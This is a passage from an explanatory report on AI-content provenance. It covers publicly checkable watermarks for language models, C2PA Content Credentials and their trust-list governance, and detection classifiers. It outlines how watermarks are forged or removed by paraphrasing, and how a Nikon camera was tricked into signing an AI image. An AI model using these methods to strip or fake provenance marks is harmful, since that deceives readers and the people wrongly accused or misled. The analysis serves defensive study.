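Still, the public gets a useful free tool. The Detector lets people check one file for marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao in a single place, which most could not do before October 2026. A small newspaper can use it without negotiating with any of these companies. If each company had kept its own watermark and detector, no single company would have had as much influence, but fewer people would have been able to find out whether a file carried one of their marks.

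Google's influence over its largest partners also has limits. OpenAI still attaches Content Credentials to its images and runs its own checking page. It rejected SynthID for text and built textGrain, which it says gives it more control over the balance between detectability and varied responses. A company of that size could develop another image watermark if Google's terms became unacceptable, although it would still have to deal with the images it had already marked with SynthID.

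A small company with an image generator has fewer options. It can develop its own watermark and hope that people find its detector, or it can ask Google for a partnership. Companies that signed the EU's Code also have to make their watermark detection interoperable by 2 February 2027, and Google has presented its SynthID partnerships as its way of doing so. A newcomer that wants to comply by joining SynthID needs the consent of Google, its competitor.

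## Public detection keys and open detectors

A provider could end the argument over access by publishing its detection key. Anyone could then check a text on their own computer, and the provider could not refuse them or see the text. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) gives two situations where this would help. A patient may want to check whether AI wrote a summary of her medical record without sending the summary to an AI company. A court hearing a case about harmful text cannot sensibly ask the company accused of generating it whether the text carries that company's watermark.

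### What a published secret key gives up

A forger could also use the published key to pick high-scoring words. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), Milis, Sander and colleagues from Meta and the University of Maryland measured how much this helps. They took 1,000 human-written answers to questions and tried to make them pass as AI output. Their attack program could see every token's watermark score, as could anyone with a published key.

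The program forged a watermark of the kind Aaronson proposed in 56% of the answers by replacing a tenth of the words. A different attack worked better against another watermark, which nudges the model towards words on a secret list. A small language model rewrote each answer, favouring high-scoring words, and 79% of the results passed as watermarked. The same kinds of attack succeeded at most 0.4% of the time without a detector to guide them. Attackers can also learn a watermark from a large collection of marked texts. This worked on most answers when the watermark depended on the two preceding tokens, but on at most 3% when it depended on three.

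A secret key can protect well against forgery, but it does much less to prevent removal. When the researchers had a language model paraphrase watermarked texts without any knowledge of the key, between 70% and 95% of the texts lost the mark, depending on the watermark. When the attacker could also see the detection scores, this rose to nearly 100%.

The team also tested a detector that answers only yes or no. Forgery stayed at about 1% or less. Removal by paraphrasing succeeded 4 to 11 percentage points more often, because the attacker could try increasingly strong rewrites and keep the first one that passed. This is fairly good evidence that a provider could offer such a detector to everyone, at least if it limited the number of queries. But the provider would still run the detector and could withdraw it.

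Removing that dependence requires a publicly detectable watermark. Anyone can check for this kind of watermark with a published key, but only the holder of a separate private key can create it.

### A signature hidden in the text

Digital signatures already work this way, so Fairoze, Garg and their co-authors hid one in the text itself. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) credits them with the first publicly detectable scheme for language models. It works as follows:

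1. The model writes a short opening passage in the usual way. In the experiments this was 16 or 32 characters long.
2. A program hashes the passage and signs the hash with the provider's private key. The signature is a string of 328 bits (ones and zeros).
3. The program scrambles those bits using a second hash of the same passage. The bits now look random, so they leave no visible pattern in the writing.
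4. The model writes the rest of the text in blocks, each of which has to carry the next one or two bits. It drafts a block, and the program hashes the draft. If the hash matches the required bits, the model keeps the block. Otherwise it drafts another.
5. To check the text, anyone can hash the blocks to recover the bits, unscramble them with the hash of the opening passage, and verify the signature with the public key.

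Suppose the next two bits are 1 and 0, and the model drafts the 16-character block "residents object", whose hash is 01. The model discards that block and drafts "residents oppose", whose hash is 10, so the model keeps it. Two bits have four possible values, so the model needs four drafts per block on average.

The hash functions are public, so a checker needs no secret, but only the provider can produce a valid signature for a new opening passage. An unmarked text has a negligible chance of containing a valid signature by accident, so nobody has to choose a detection threshold.

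In the experiments, checking a signature took about a hundredth of a second when its starting position was known. GPT-4 Turbo graded the quality of 250 passages for each setting, all written by the small open-weight model Mistral 7B. Its scores for marked and unmarked text did not differ significantly.

### How much text a signature needs

The length of text depends on how many signature bits each token can carry:

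tokens needed = bits in the signature / bits per token

At one bit per token, a 328-bit signature would need 328 tokens. Fairoze and colleagues needed about 1,000 tokens in their most compact setting, or roughly a third of a bit per token. A setting that gave the model more freedom in each block took about 2,000. At the usual rate of three English words to four tokens, the two settings need about 750 and 1,500 words.

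Signatures made with ECDSA and RSA, two widely used methods, are even longer. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) gives minimum sizes of 512 bits for ECDSA and 3,072 bits for RSA at a standard level of security. At a third of a bit per token, an ECDSA signature would need about 1,500 tokens and an RSA signature more than 9,000. The researchers do not expect signatures to become much shorter soon.

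A secret-key watermark degrades gradually, so even a short text gives some evidence, whereas a signature check either passes or fails. At the tested rates, a 500-word essay would have no room for a signature, and a 1,000-token article that lost its last paragraph would fail the check. Longer texts can carry several signatures in a row, but an untouched stretch must be twice as long as a signature to guarantee that it contains a whole one. A shorter stretch could begin just after one signature starts and stop just before the next one ends.

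### What one changed word does

Suppose the text carries two bits per block. The 328-bit signature then occupies 164 blocks, and an editor changes one word in block 83.

The first 82 blocks still give the correct bits. But each hash covers its own block and all the blocks since the opening passage, so the change affects every hash from block 83 onwards. The last 164 bits become random, so about 82 of them will be wrong, and even one wrong bit makes the signature invalid. If the editor changes the opening passage instead, the checker will have the wrong hashes for both verifying and unscrambling.

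The experimental program also found the blocks by counting characters, so if the editor replaced "big" with "large", every later block would begin two characters too early. Hashing each block separately would limit the damage from a replacement of equal length, but the altered block would still have a three-in-four chance of giving the wrong bits.

Error correction adds spare bits that let a checker repair some mistakes. The tested version used 32 spare bits and could tolerate two faulty blocks. This lets the model write a predictable word even when the hash is wrong, but it cannot repair the damage in the example above. A stronger code could repair more, but each added bit requires more text.

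### What the signature covers

The design has another weakness that could lead to false accusations. The private key signs only the opening passage, so someone with a genuine text could copy its first 16 characters, extract the signature, and use their own language model to write a completely different continuation whose blocks hash to the same bits. The resulting text would pass verification with the public key.

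The paper's formal guarantee allows for this, because it does not apply when the forged text repeats a stretch of genuine output at least as long as the opening passage. A longer opening passage would force the forger to copy more, but the continuation would remain unprotected. Duan, Xiang and Zhang (2025) likewise warn in *PVMark* that attackers can exploit the text features that this kind of public detection relies on.

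In *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) set a stricter goal, that a text should pass the check if and only if it closely resembles something the watermarked model wrote. Ordinary signatures cannot do this because any change to the text invalidates them. The researchers therefore construct a "robust" signature, which remains valid for texts close to the signed one. It relies on a hash that compresses a text but still lets a checker tell whether another text differs from it in only a few places.

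Their scheme has a public-key version, and the checker can also recover the original wording. A teacher could compare a student's essay with the AI passage it came from and judge how much the student had changed, which would be much fairer than relying on a positive result alone. So far, though, the scheme is a mathematical construction, and its guarantee covers only substituted words, not inserted or deleted ones.

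### Replacing exact recovery with many small votes

*DHMark* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) avoids hiding a whole signature in the text. The provider signs a 32-bit identifier and publishes it in a registry. A program expands the identifier into 96 yes-or-no questions, and each token the model writes is a vote on one of them. A checker counts the votes and compares the majority answers with the signed entries in the registry. Changing a few words alters only a few votes, so the mark can survive small edits.

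The team tested this on 30 texts of 2,000 tokens each. The detector recognised all 30 before editing, and 29 after the team deleted or replaced a tenth of the tokens at random. It accepted none of the unmarked texts.

The threshold stated for that last result is puzzling. It requires a text to agree with an identifier on half the questions, but by the paper's formula an unmarked text should agree on about half by chance. Many of the unmarked texts should therefore have passed, so the program may score agreement differently from the formula.

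The larger problem is that the prototype's public check is only a placeholder. It lacks the cryptography that would let outsiders verify votes without being able to calculate them in advance. If anyone could calculate the votes, a forger could write text to match an identifier already in the registry. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and also note that a watermarked passage pasted into another document can still pass, so a match does not show that the provider's model wrote the whole document.

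### Pseudorandom codes

An error-correcting code lets a receiver recover a message from a damaged copy, but the regular structure that makes this possible would leave patterns in AI text generated with it. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) constructed a code whose output looks random without the decoding key. A model can use this output in place of ordinary random numbers when choosing words, and the detector treats the finished text as a damaged copy of that output.

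In theory, given enough text, this watermark can survive random substitutions at any fixed rate below 50% and random deletions at any fixed rate below 100%. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) describes how image generators can use the same idea to choose the random noise from which they build a picture.

The term "public-key" is misleading here. In Christ and Gunn's public-key version, the encoder is public, so anyone can produce the code, but only the holder of the decoding key can recognise it. An outside checker needs the reverse. Christ and Gunn also describe watermarks with public attribution, which use digital signatures, but Lin and colleagues point out that these are no longer resistant to editing.

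Security has also been hard to achieve in practice. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) presented three attacks on the original construction. One removes the watermark by adding noise, and better parameters do little to stop it in texts of the length language models normally write. According to *Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed–Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking* (2026), the earlier attacks could detect a supposedly hidden watermark in about four million operations, which is very little work for a computer. Full security would require texts far longer than current models produce.

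Researchers are still improving the codes. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) aims for watermarks that survive a small number of edits, even when the editor knows the secret key. An open detector would need that robustness because attackers could study everything in it.

### Separate networks for marking and checking

Another approach is to train one neural network to add a watermark and another to detect it, then publish only the detector. Aiwei Liu and colleagues proposed this for text in 2024. Anyone can then check a text by running the detector, and no signature has to fit into the text.

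The security of the two-network scheme depends on how hard it is to reconstruct the marking network from the published detector. Duan and colleagues argue that an attacker could use the detector to train a copy, particularly when the watermark depends on only a few preceding words. Forging a digital signature would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers have studied for decades, whereas with two networks people have to trust that nobody has yet found a good enough training method.

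### Proving that a secret check was honest

A provider can also keep the key secret and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran the detector correctly. Such a proof lets others check that a calculation was correct without seeing the private data that went into it. Duan, Xiang and Zhang applied such proofs to text watermarks, including SynthID-Text.

The provider first publishes a hash of its key, which commits the provider to that key without revealing it. When somebody questions a text, the provider runs the detector and produces a proof that covers each step, from combining the key with the preceding words to adding up the scores. Anyone can verify the proof in under two seconds. If the provider used a different key to deny generating a text, that key would not match the published hash.

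Preparing the proof for 2,000 tokens took about 175 seconds with SynthID-Text and 30 seconds with a simpler watermark, on a server with one consumer graphics card. That is slow for a search engine but acceptable for a disciplinary hearing. But a provider would probably have to change its watermark first, because the method replaces the usual random-number function with hashes that take less computation to prove. *Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (2025) applies a similar approach to AI-written code, with a single proof that anyone can verify.

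For the accused student, a proof would rule out a faulty or dishonest calculation. She would still need the provider to run the check, and she or the university would have to give the provider the essay.

### Publishing half of the watermark

Milis and colleagues offer a compromise that would need less new cryptography. The model picks one of two keys at random for each token. The provider publishes one key and keeps the other secret. In a genuine text, both halves of the watermark should be about equally strong. An attacker who uses the public key to forge or remove the mark will change mainly the public half, creating an imbalance that the provider can detect.

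The method works with SynthID-Text as well as with Meta's own TextSeal, so Google or Anthropic could adopt it for new text. It also works on texts of a few hundred tokens, which are too short to contain a hidden signature.

The protection is only partial. The most effective forger in the tests changed about a fifth of the words and aimed for a score that would not look suspicious. Nearly all of these forgeries passed the public detector, and 45% also passed the provider's private tests. Paraphrasing without any key hid 81% of watermarked texts from the private tests, and an attacker with full access to the public half could raise this to 99%.

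The split also leaves the public unable to tell whether someone forged the public half of the mark. Anyone can find that half, but only the provider, or a partner licensed to use the full detector, can compare it with the other half. In a dispute over a forged text, everyone would still have to rely on the provider.

### Images and released detectors

A picture has more room for hidden data than a page of text, but public image watermarks have their own difficulties. In their 2025 study, Fairoze and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, first hid a signature in the lowest-order bits of the pixel values, in effect storing a Content Credential inside the picture. Anyone could check the signature and nobody could forge it, but ordinary compression would destroy it.

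To survive resizing and compression, their full design signs a fingerprint of the picture, a list of numbers that a neural network calculates from what the picture shows. An ordinary watermark carries the fingerprint and the signature. A checker extracts them, verifies the signature, and confirms that the fingerprint still matches the picture.

The researchers proved that the design would work if its parts were good enough, then tested whether they were. One of the best fingerprinting networks scored 0.986 out of 1 at telling matching pictures from unrelated ones, where guessing would score 0.5. After an attacker changed each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, the score fell to 0.057, so the network was almost always wrong. Such an attacker could attach a genuine signature to a different picture. The researchers broke every network they tested, although the more accurate ones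 resisted better.

Watermarks also have limited space. The researchers cite a limit of about 200 bits for TrustMark, an openly available image watermark, and SynthID-O holds even less. The smallest signature they consider for standard security takes 384 bits, not counting the fingerprint. A watermark could instead point to a database that stores both, but checks would then stop whenever the database was offline, and its operator would be another gatekeeper.

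Meta has released working watermarking software rather than wait for a watermark that nobody can forge. It has published the marking program and the detector for both AudioSeal (speech) and Video Seal (video). The code for TextSeal is also public, under a licence that lets anyone modify and reuse it. People don't need to create an account or upload their content to run these tools, and researchers can attack them without asking permission.

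However, open software is not the same as a publicly detectable watermark. Anyone can use the released marking program, so its mark shows only that somebody ran the program, not that Meta's AI made the file. A company that wants the mark to identify its own models has to train a private version, and outsiders then need access to the matching detector.

Publishing keys and detectors has been most useful for showing what attackers can do. Researchers who could inspect every score measured the forgery rates for text, which outsiders could not have done on Claude's closed detector. In 2021, Apple put a fingerprinting network called NeuralHash on users' devices to recognise known images of child sexual abuse. Researchers soon found ways to make unrelated pictures produce matching fingerprints.

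### How the designs compare

By October 2026, according to Milis and colleagues, no cryptographic design for text was robust, fast and publicly checkable at once.

| Design | Who can check | Who can forge | Editing it survives | What people must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published secret key | Anyone | Anyone | Some rewriting, if the text is long | That nobody forged the mark |
| Signature hidden in text | Anyone | The provider, or anyone who reuses a genuine opening passage | Trimming that leaves one signature intact | The private-key holder |
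| Robust signature | Anyone, in the public-key version | The provider | A limited number of substitutions | The private-key holder, and a theory without a working product |
| Votes and a signed registry | Anyone, once the missing cryptography exists | Possibly anyone, for identifiers already in the registry | Loss of a tenth of the tokens, in 2,000-token texts | The provider and its registry |
| Pseudorandom code | The holder of the decoding key | The key holder, or anyone if the encoder is public | Heavy random damage in theory, if the text is long enough | The key holder's answer |
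| Separate networks | Anyone with the detector | Anyone who can reconstruct the marking network | No guaranteed amount | That reconstruction is too hard |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The provider runs the check and anyone can verify it | The provider | As much as the underlying watermark | The provider's willingness to run the check |
| Split key | Anyone for one half, the provider for both | Anyone for the public half, and sometimes for both | Light edits, but often not paraphrasing | The provider's private verdict |
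| Signed image fingerprint | Anyone | The provider, or anyone who can fool the fingerprint | Resizing and compression, if the parts work | The fingerprinting network |

### What a public key would take from the provider

If a provider had a publicly detectable watermark without these weaknesses, the accused student could run the tests for her defence herself, and an independent examiner could write a new program to repeat them. Neither would need to ask the provider's permission or show it the essay. The provider could not give different people different answers, and if the watermark used a signature, the provider would have no threshold to set.

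This openness would also help people who want to hide their use of AI, since they could check after each edit whether the watermark was gone. An open detector helps someone wrongly accused more than it helps a university trying to catch careful cheats, who can already paraphrase.

The provider would still decide which models and countries to cover. Because it would hold the private key, it could put a valid mark on text its model never wrote, and no outsider could tell. It could also change keys. Anyone who had saved the old public key could keep checking old texts but would need the new one for everything written after the change.

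A public key also doesn't show who owns it. As with Content Credentials, a checking program would need a trust list, and the people who maintain that list would decide whose watermarks the program recognises.

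## Signed metadata and the list of trusted signers

C2PA already has a trust list for Content Credentials. A checking program that follows C2PA's rules treats a signer as trusted only if its certificate comes from an issuer on that list. Eleven organisations govern C2PA, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta.

### Making and checking a credential

When ChatGPT removes the parked van from the Ghent newsletter's photograph, OpenAI's software attaches a Content Credential. C2PA (2025) explained the format in a paper answering common questions about it. In outline, the software does the following:

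1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file. One of them has to list actions such as "created" or "edited". Others can record the original photograph and the prompt that the editor typed.
2. It adds another required assertion, a hash of the picture. This ties the record to one particular file.
3. It gathers the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which an issuer vouches that the matching public key belongs to this product. The issuer may hold a certificate from a higher issuer, so the certificates form a chain.
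5. It can ask a time-stamping service to confirm when the signature existed. Without a time-stamp, the credential becomes invalid when the certificate expires.

A reader's checking program recalculates the hash, tests the signature with the public key and follows the chain of certificates upwards. These steps are arithmetic, so two competently written programs will get the same answer. The program then looks for the issuer on the C2PA trust list.

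C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) calls a credential "valid" if nobody has tampered with it or the file, and "trusted" if the signer's certificate also leads back to the list of trusted signers.

C2PA keeps a separate public list of products that have passed its Conformance Program, and the issuers on the trust list may give signing certificates only to those products. A toolmaker therefore needs C2PA's approval even though it never appears on the trust list.

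### A toolmaker with her own certificate

Suppose a programmer makes a free photo editor for small newspapers and creates her own certificate, which costs nothing. The publishers in Ghent use her editor to crop the town hall picture, and it adds a new credential that refers back to OpenAI's. A rival editor from an approved company would do the same, with one difference:

| Check | Her own certificate | Certificate from a listed issuer |
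|---|---|---|
| The picture matches the hash | Yes | Yes |
| The signature matches the public key | Yes | Yes |
| The chain leads to a listed issuer | No | Yes |
| Result | Valid | Trusted |

Some of C2PA's test files carry a test certificate that is not on the list used by Verify, C2PA's public checking site. The site therefore reports that their credentials came from "an unknown source", and readers may see the same message for other files whose signer is not on the list.

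Her editing software could even make the picture look less trustworthy than if it had added no signed metadata. C2PA's design guidance treats a signature from an untrusted source as a break in the file's history, and its example labels that step an "untrusted edit". A reader might conclude that somebody had tampered with the photograph when the publishers had only cropped it.

The warning can expose forgeries. *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026* (Wondrasek, 2026) describes how the security researcher Neal Krawetz forged a credential that carried the camera maker Leica's correct address. Every checking tool accepted the signature as mathematically correct. Only the Content Credentials site raised a doubt, because it also compared the certificate with a list of trusted signers. But this comparison does not distinguish a forger from an honest programmer who isn't on the list.

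She could ask the makers of checking programs to trust her certificate directly, or to use a rival list. However, approved checking programs must consult C2PA's list, and a rival list would help her only if the programs her readers already use adopted it.

### What approval involves

C2PA opened the Conformance Program on 4 June 2025. It already had an interim list of accepted certificates, which it froze on 1 January 2026. Files signed under the interim list remain valid under the older rules, but approved programs have to show them differently from files signed under the new rules.

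A toolmaker first submits a form expressing interest, then signs a legal agreement with C2PA and supplies evidence such as diagrams and documentation, according to *C2PA conformance program*, a guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-funded group that publishes open-source tools for the format. The toolmaker must explain how its product creates and stores its keys and prevents abuse. C2PA's staff follow up on anything unclear.

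A successful applicant receives a conformance letter and takes it to a listed issuer. One issuer, SSL.com, explains in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* that it checks the company's registration, its contact details and the product before issuing a certificate.

The program has two assurance levels. Level 2 requires stronger protection, including keys stored in secure hardware and fresh evidence about the product's security when it requests a certificate. The issuer writes the level into the certificate, so verification software can read it. A newsroom could in principle accept Level 1 for ordinary pictures and insist on Level 2 for disputed ones.

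C2PA began by relying on applicants' own assertions for much of this, because it had no mechanism yet for confirming that they met the requirements. Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) summarises a talk in which Scott Perry, who helped design the program, described this arrangement shortly before the launch. He expected independent assessments, higher assurance levels and program fees to follow.

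By July 2026, C2PA was telling buyers that a pass was an "independent signal" of correctness and security. That seems too strong if the evidence still comes mainly from the applicant. C2PA's 2025 paper says the program allows third-party testing, which is weaker than requiring it. A reviewer who reads a description of a camera's security may miss flaws that an attacker with the camera would find.

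Money is probably not the main obstacle for the programmer. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, the standard has no licence fee and toolmakers can apply without becoming members. Issuers set their own prices for certificates, and SSL.com offers one Level 1 certificate free for a year, with 10,000 time-stamps. But she would still have to sign the agreement, write the security document and wait her turn. SSL.com gives its premium customers templates and access to specialists, which suggests the paperwork is considerable.

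### Who has got through

By 14 May 2026, just over eleven months after the program opened, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, which is fewer than three companies a month. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and C2PA warned buyers of a queue. Approving 120 more companies at that pace would take over three and a half years. However, C2PA expects the number of approved products to grow much faster, and some of those companies may never apply.

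In February 2026, C2PA's *News* page reported that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. Many of them may be using software from one of the 31 approved companies, so comparing the two numbers could understate the program's reach.

Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the highest level. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* names people from Google and the chip designer Arm among the co-chairs of the task force behind the program. Nobody has published evidence that Google got special treatment, but the programmer still has to ask for approval from a body that a large competitor helps run.

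Established certificate companies were among the early issuers on the list. In early 2026, Wondrasek confirmed that DigiCert and SSL.com were on it. The list was also open to less familiar companies. In January 2026, Tauth Labs, which sells content authentication to customers including local governments and financial firms, announced that it had joined the list and could issue credentials that Adobe, Google, OpenAI and LinkedIn recognise.

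### Nikon takes back its certificates

In September 2025, a photographer known as Horshack found a way to make the Nikon Z6 III sign a fake picture. According to Wondrasek, Horshack encoded an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane as a Nikon raw file. The camera's mode for combining several exposures into one picture accepted the file without checking where it came from, and the camera signed the result with a genuine Nikon credential.

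Nikon revoked every certificate it had issued for the Z6 III and suspended its authenticity service. Programs that check signatures are meant to reject a revoked certificate even if it has not expired. Nikon had little choice, because a genuine photograph and a fake made by Horshack's method carried equally valid signatures.

The revocation also affected photographers who had done nothing wrong. Nikon told them the credentials on their existing pictures no longer counted as proof of provenance. They had to connect their cameras to Nikon's cloud service to remove the old certificates. A photographer who had sold a picture to a newspaper as verifiable could not restore that status, however strong the other evidence of its provenance.

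Meanwhile, the fake could still pass because the common checking tools, including the open-source c2patool, did not look for revoked certificates by default. Looking for them can mean contacting the issuer over the internet, which is slow and sometimes fails. With the check switched on, c2patool rejected the Nikon files. Horshack asked its developers to change the default.

Time-stamps could reduce the damage in a case like this. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, a time-stamp lets a checking program confirm that someone signed a file while the certificate was still valid, even if the issuer has since revoked it. Honest photographs time-stamped before the revocation would still pass the check, but so would any fakes time-stamped by then.

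Nikon, not C2PA, made the decision in this case, so control over Content Credentials is less centralised than the single trust list suggests. C2PA decides which issuers to trust, but a manufacturer or issuer can withdraw trust from thousands of files at once, and the owners of those files have no say in either decision.

### Who runs C2PA

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021. C2PA is a project of the Joint Development Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that provides the legal framework for standards projects.

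C2PA's *Membership* page listed eleven steering members in late November 2026: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic. TikTok moved up from general membership in July. Arm and Intel now have lower levels of membership, and Apple is not on the list at all.

| Level | How to join | Annual fee | Part in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | By invitation | $27,000 | Governs C2PA and votes on final standards |
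| General | By application | $5,000 | Can vote in working groups |
| Contributor | Open to all | None | Can join designated working groups, but has no vote if consensus fails |

The two paid levels also require Linux Foundation membership, and C2PA (2025) mentions a cheaper tier for non-profits. The $27,000 fee is negligible for a company like Google. A small company might be able to afford it too, but paying the fee does not guarantee an invitation.

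Under the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025), committee members try to reach consensus. If they cannot, a proposal needs the votes of 75% of the active voting members, and each organisation has one vote. With all eleven members active, a proposal needs nine votes to pass, so any three members can block it. At least six of the eleven (Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) offer generative AI tools. Any three of these six could block a proposal, but all six together would need three more votes to pass one.

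The patent terms help outsiders more than the voting rules do. Under the Joint Development Foundation's agreement in use before October 2025, companies in the technical working group had to license their patents essential to the standard without royalties, except for any patent they excluded by giving notice before C2PA adopted the text. Companies outside the group are not bound by this promise, so patent claims are still possible. But it stops a participant from quietly helping to write its own patent into the standard and then charging everyone to use it.

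C2PA has also sought recognition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In October 2024, it expected its specification to become a global standard in early 2025, and in May 2025 Perry still expected this to happen that year. C2PA's July 2026 guidance does not mention an ISO standard. Publication as an ISO standard would give national standards bodies a say in the specification, but would not by itself give them control of the trust list, which C2PA runs under separate rules. C2PA's steering committee has to approve any submission to another standards body.

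### What an outsider can change

The programmer with the photo editor can read the specification, build on the open-source code and define her own kinds of assertion without anyone's permission. If she joins as a contributor, she can also propose wording for the standard and argue for it.

She would find it harder to change the approval process. The steering committee governs the program, and neither contributors nor general members have a seat on it, even though the general members include WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video evidence. The agreement also bars members from disclosing unpublished discussions without approval, so outsiders may hear of a proposal only after members have settled most of it.

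The older agreement allowed written appeals against the steering committee's decisions. Since October 2025, only steering members can appeal those decisions, and only over procedural errors.

If C2PA rejected her product, she could cite her contract. According to Trust over IP, the program's legal agreements provide for mediation and dispute resolution. The publishers in Ghent have no such agreement. If a checking program labels their picture an untrusted edit, in practice they can only complain to the toolmaker or to the company that runs the checker.

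### The World Privacy Forum's criticisms

*Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a report for the public interest research group World Privacy Forum, examined the system from the perspective of people who make and share media. The report found that C2PA had not published its criteria for the interim trust list or said who applied them. As of July 2025, little was public about the tests in the new program or the people who managed it.

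This criticism is now somewhat weaker. C2PA points to published rules for issuers and security requirements for products, and anyone can browse its lists. Its 2025 paper describes the program as transparent, unbiased and open to any issuer that meets the requirements. But the World Privacy Forum did not review the new program, and published requirements do not show how C2PA's reviewers apply them in difficult cases.

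Kaye and Dixon also worry about people whose files lack an accepted credential. A researcher who tested the system on an election observation mission told them that warnings about an "unknown" origin would confuse the public and cause distrust. One camera maker planned to offer the feature only to selected media outlets, through a separate licence, so a freelance photographer with the same camera could be unable to produce the same proof.

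According to C2PA, a credential shows whether the record is intact and whether the signer is on a known list, not whether the content is true. This is a fair description of the technology, but people may not read the labels that way. C2PA itself advises users to treat content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously". People may also take valid credentials as proof that content is true. Kaye and Dixon describe a media company that presented a video as verified with Content Credentials and later admitted that somebody had misleadingly edited older footage into it.

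Privacy concerns are more serious for people in dangerous places. Metadata can identify a particular phone and, through it, the owner. C2PA's own study of possible harms warns that governments could require people to sign content with official digital certificates, then use those signatures to persecute journalists.

C2PA has tried to limit this risk. It wants creators to choose whether to include personal details, and it lets them remove some sensitive assertions later. Since January 2024, the core standard has covered hardware and software, not people or organisations. Another group now writes an identity extension, which can draw on government documents and social media accounts. This separation protects photographers whose tools do not use the extension, but it does little for someone whose government or employer insists on it. The World Privacy Forum also notes that C2PA cannot enforce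 its privacy guidance on companies that build with the standard.

### What happened with web certificates

C2PA defends its design by pointing out that web browsers have used the same type of certificate for decades. A website's certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real owner of the address. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each decide which issuers their software trusts.

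Certificates used to cost money and take effort to install, so many small sites went without them. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer that opened to the public in December 2015, made them free and automatic. It now serves hundreds of millions of sites. At first, though, an established issuer, IdenTrust, had to vouch for its certificates until software makers accepted Let's Encrypt directly. The last major one did not do so until 2018.

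Browser makers kept their control over issuers after certificates became free. In 2017, Google and Mozilla decided to phase out trust in certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, because it had repeatedly failed to issue them properly. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert. The browser makers' decision was a drastic use of power, but it protected the public from an issuer that had become unreliable.

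Free certificates may even have given browser makers more power. In July 2018, when any site could already get one, Google's Chrome began to label every site without encryption "Not secure". The warning would have been much harder to justify if small sites still had to pay for certificates. If Content Credentials become cheap and common, platforms could likewise start to treat their absence as a bad sign. More companies will have a reason to sign now that the EU's Code calls for signed metadata from AI providers.

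C2PA is stricter than Let's Encrypt, which checks only that an applicant controls a web address. A computer can do that in seconds, but no comparable test can show that a camera won't sign fakes, as the Nikon case showed. C2PA therefore evaluates each product before an issuer can give it a certificate. This may be justified, but free certificates alone cannot help small toolmakers the way Let's Encrypt helped small websites. C2PA would also have to make the evaluation quick and cheap.

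Browser makers also keep separate lists of trusted issuers. If one rejects an issuer, the others can still accept it, and the public can see the disagreement. Approved programs for checking Content Credentials all use the same C2PA list, which makes results more consistent but leaves a rejected issuer without a comparable alternative.

### Getting the credential in front of a reader

Approval helps the programmer little if the credential never reaches viewers, and uploading a file often removes it. A large content delivery network, which stores and sends images for other companies' websites, told the World Privacy Forum that it discards existing credentials unless the customer turns on a setting to preserve them.

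C2PA's remedy is to keep a second copy of the credential in an online store. A checking program can find that copy through a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture. This works only while the store's operator keeps it running.

Platforms then choose what to show. LinkedIn and YouTube display some Content Credentials. Kaye and Dixon found one early adopter that read and displayed them only if the certificate came from a listed issuer. That service would not show the credential from the programmer's photo editor at all, even with a warning.

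After testing the system for two weeks in 2025, the photography site PetaPixel judged it mostly useless and blamed the way companies had introduced it (*Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*). Support has grown since then, but the publishers in Ghent still need every company that handles their photograph to cooperate. Even if they choose a mailing service that preserves the credential, they cannot make their subscribers' mail programs display it.

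## Classifiers that work without a provider's key

A classifier doesn't need a detection key or a place on a trust list. If independent companies can recognise AI content with classifiers, it matters much less who may use Claude's watermark detector or whose signature C2PA accepts. The student accused of using Claude, or the university, could take her essay to a company with no ties to Anthropic.

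Some companies make classifiers that work without a provider's key, and researchers tested several of them in 2025 and 2026. The best ones almost never flag human writing from before ChatGPT. They catch AI text much less consistently, because a new model or a simple rewriting tool can defeat them.

### How a classifier learns

Developers train a classifier on examples of human and AI writing. For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Nakajima and Mizuno took 4,000 abstracts that a leading science journal published before ChatGPT existed and had 23 language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite each one. An abstract and its rewrite describe the same research, so a classifier cannot separate them by topic and has to learn differences in wording.

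The researchers trained a small language model on 3,164 of the human abstracts, each paired with one rewrite, to give the rewrites higher scores. They then tested it on 791 papers it had not seen.

Pangram, a detection company, also trains on human samples and AI samples that closely match them, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, notes that Pangram uses hard-negative mining, in which developers look for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags and retrain it on them.

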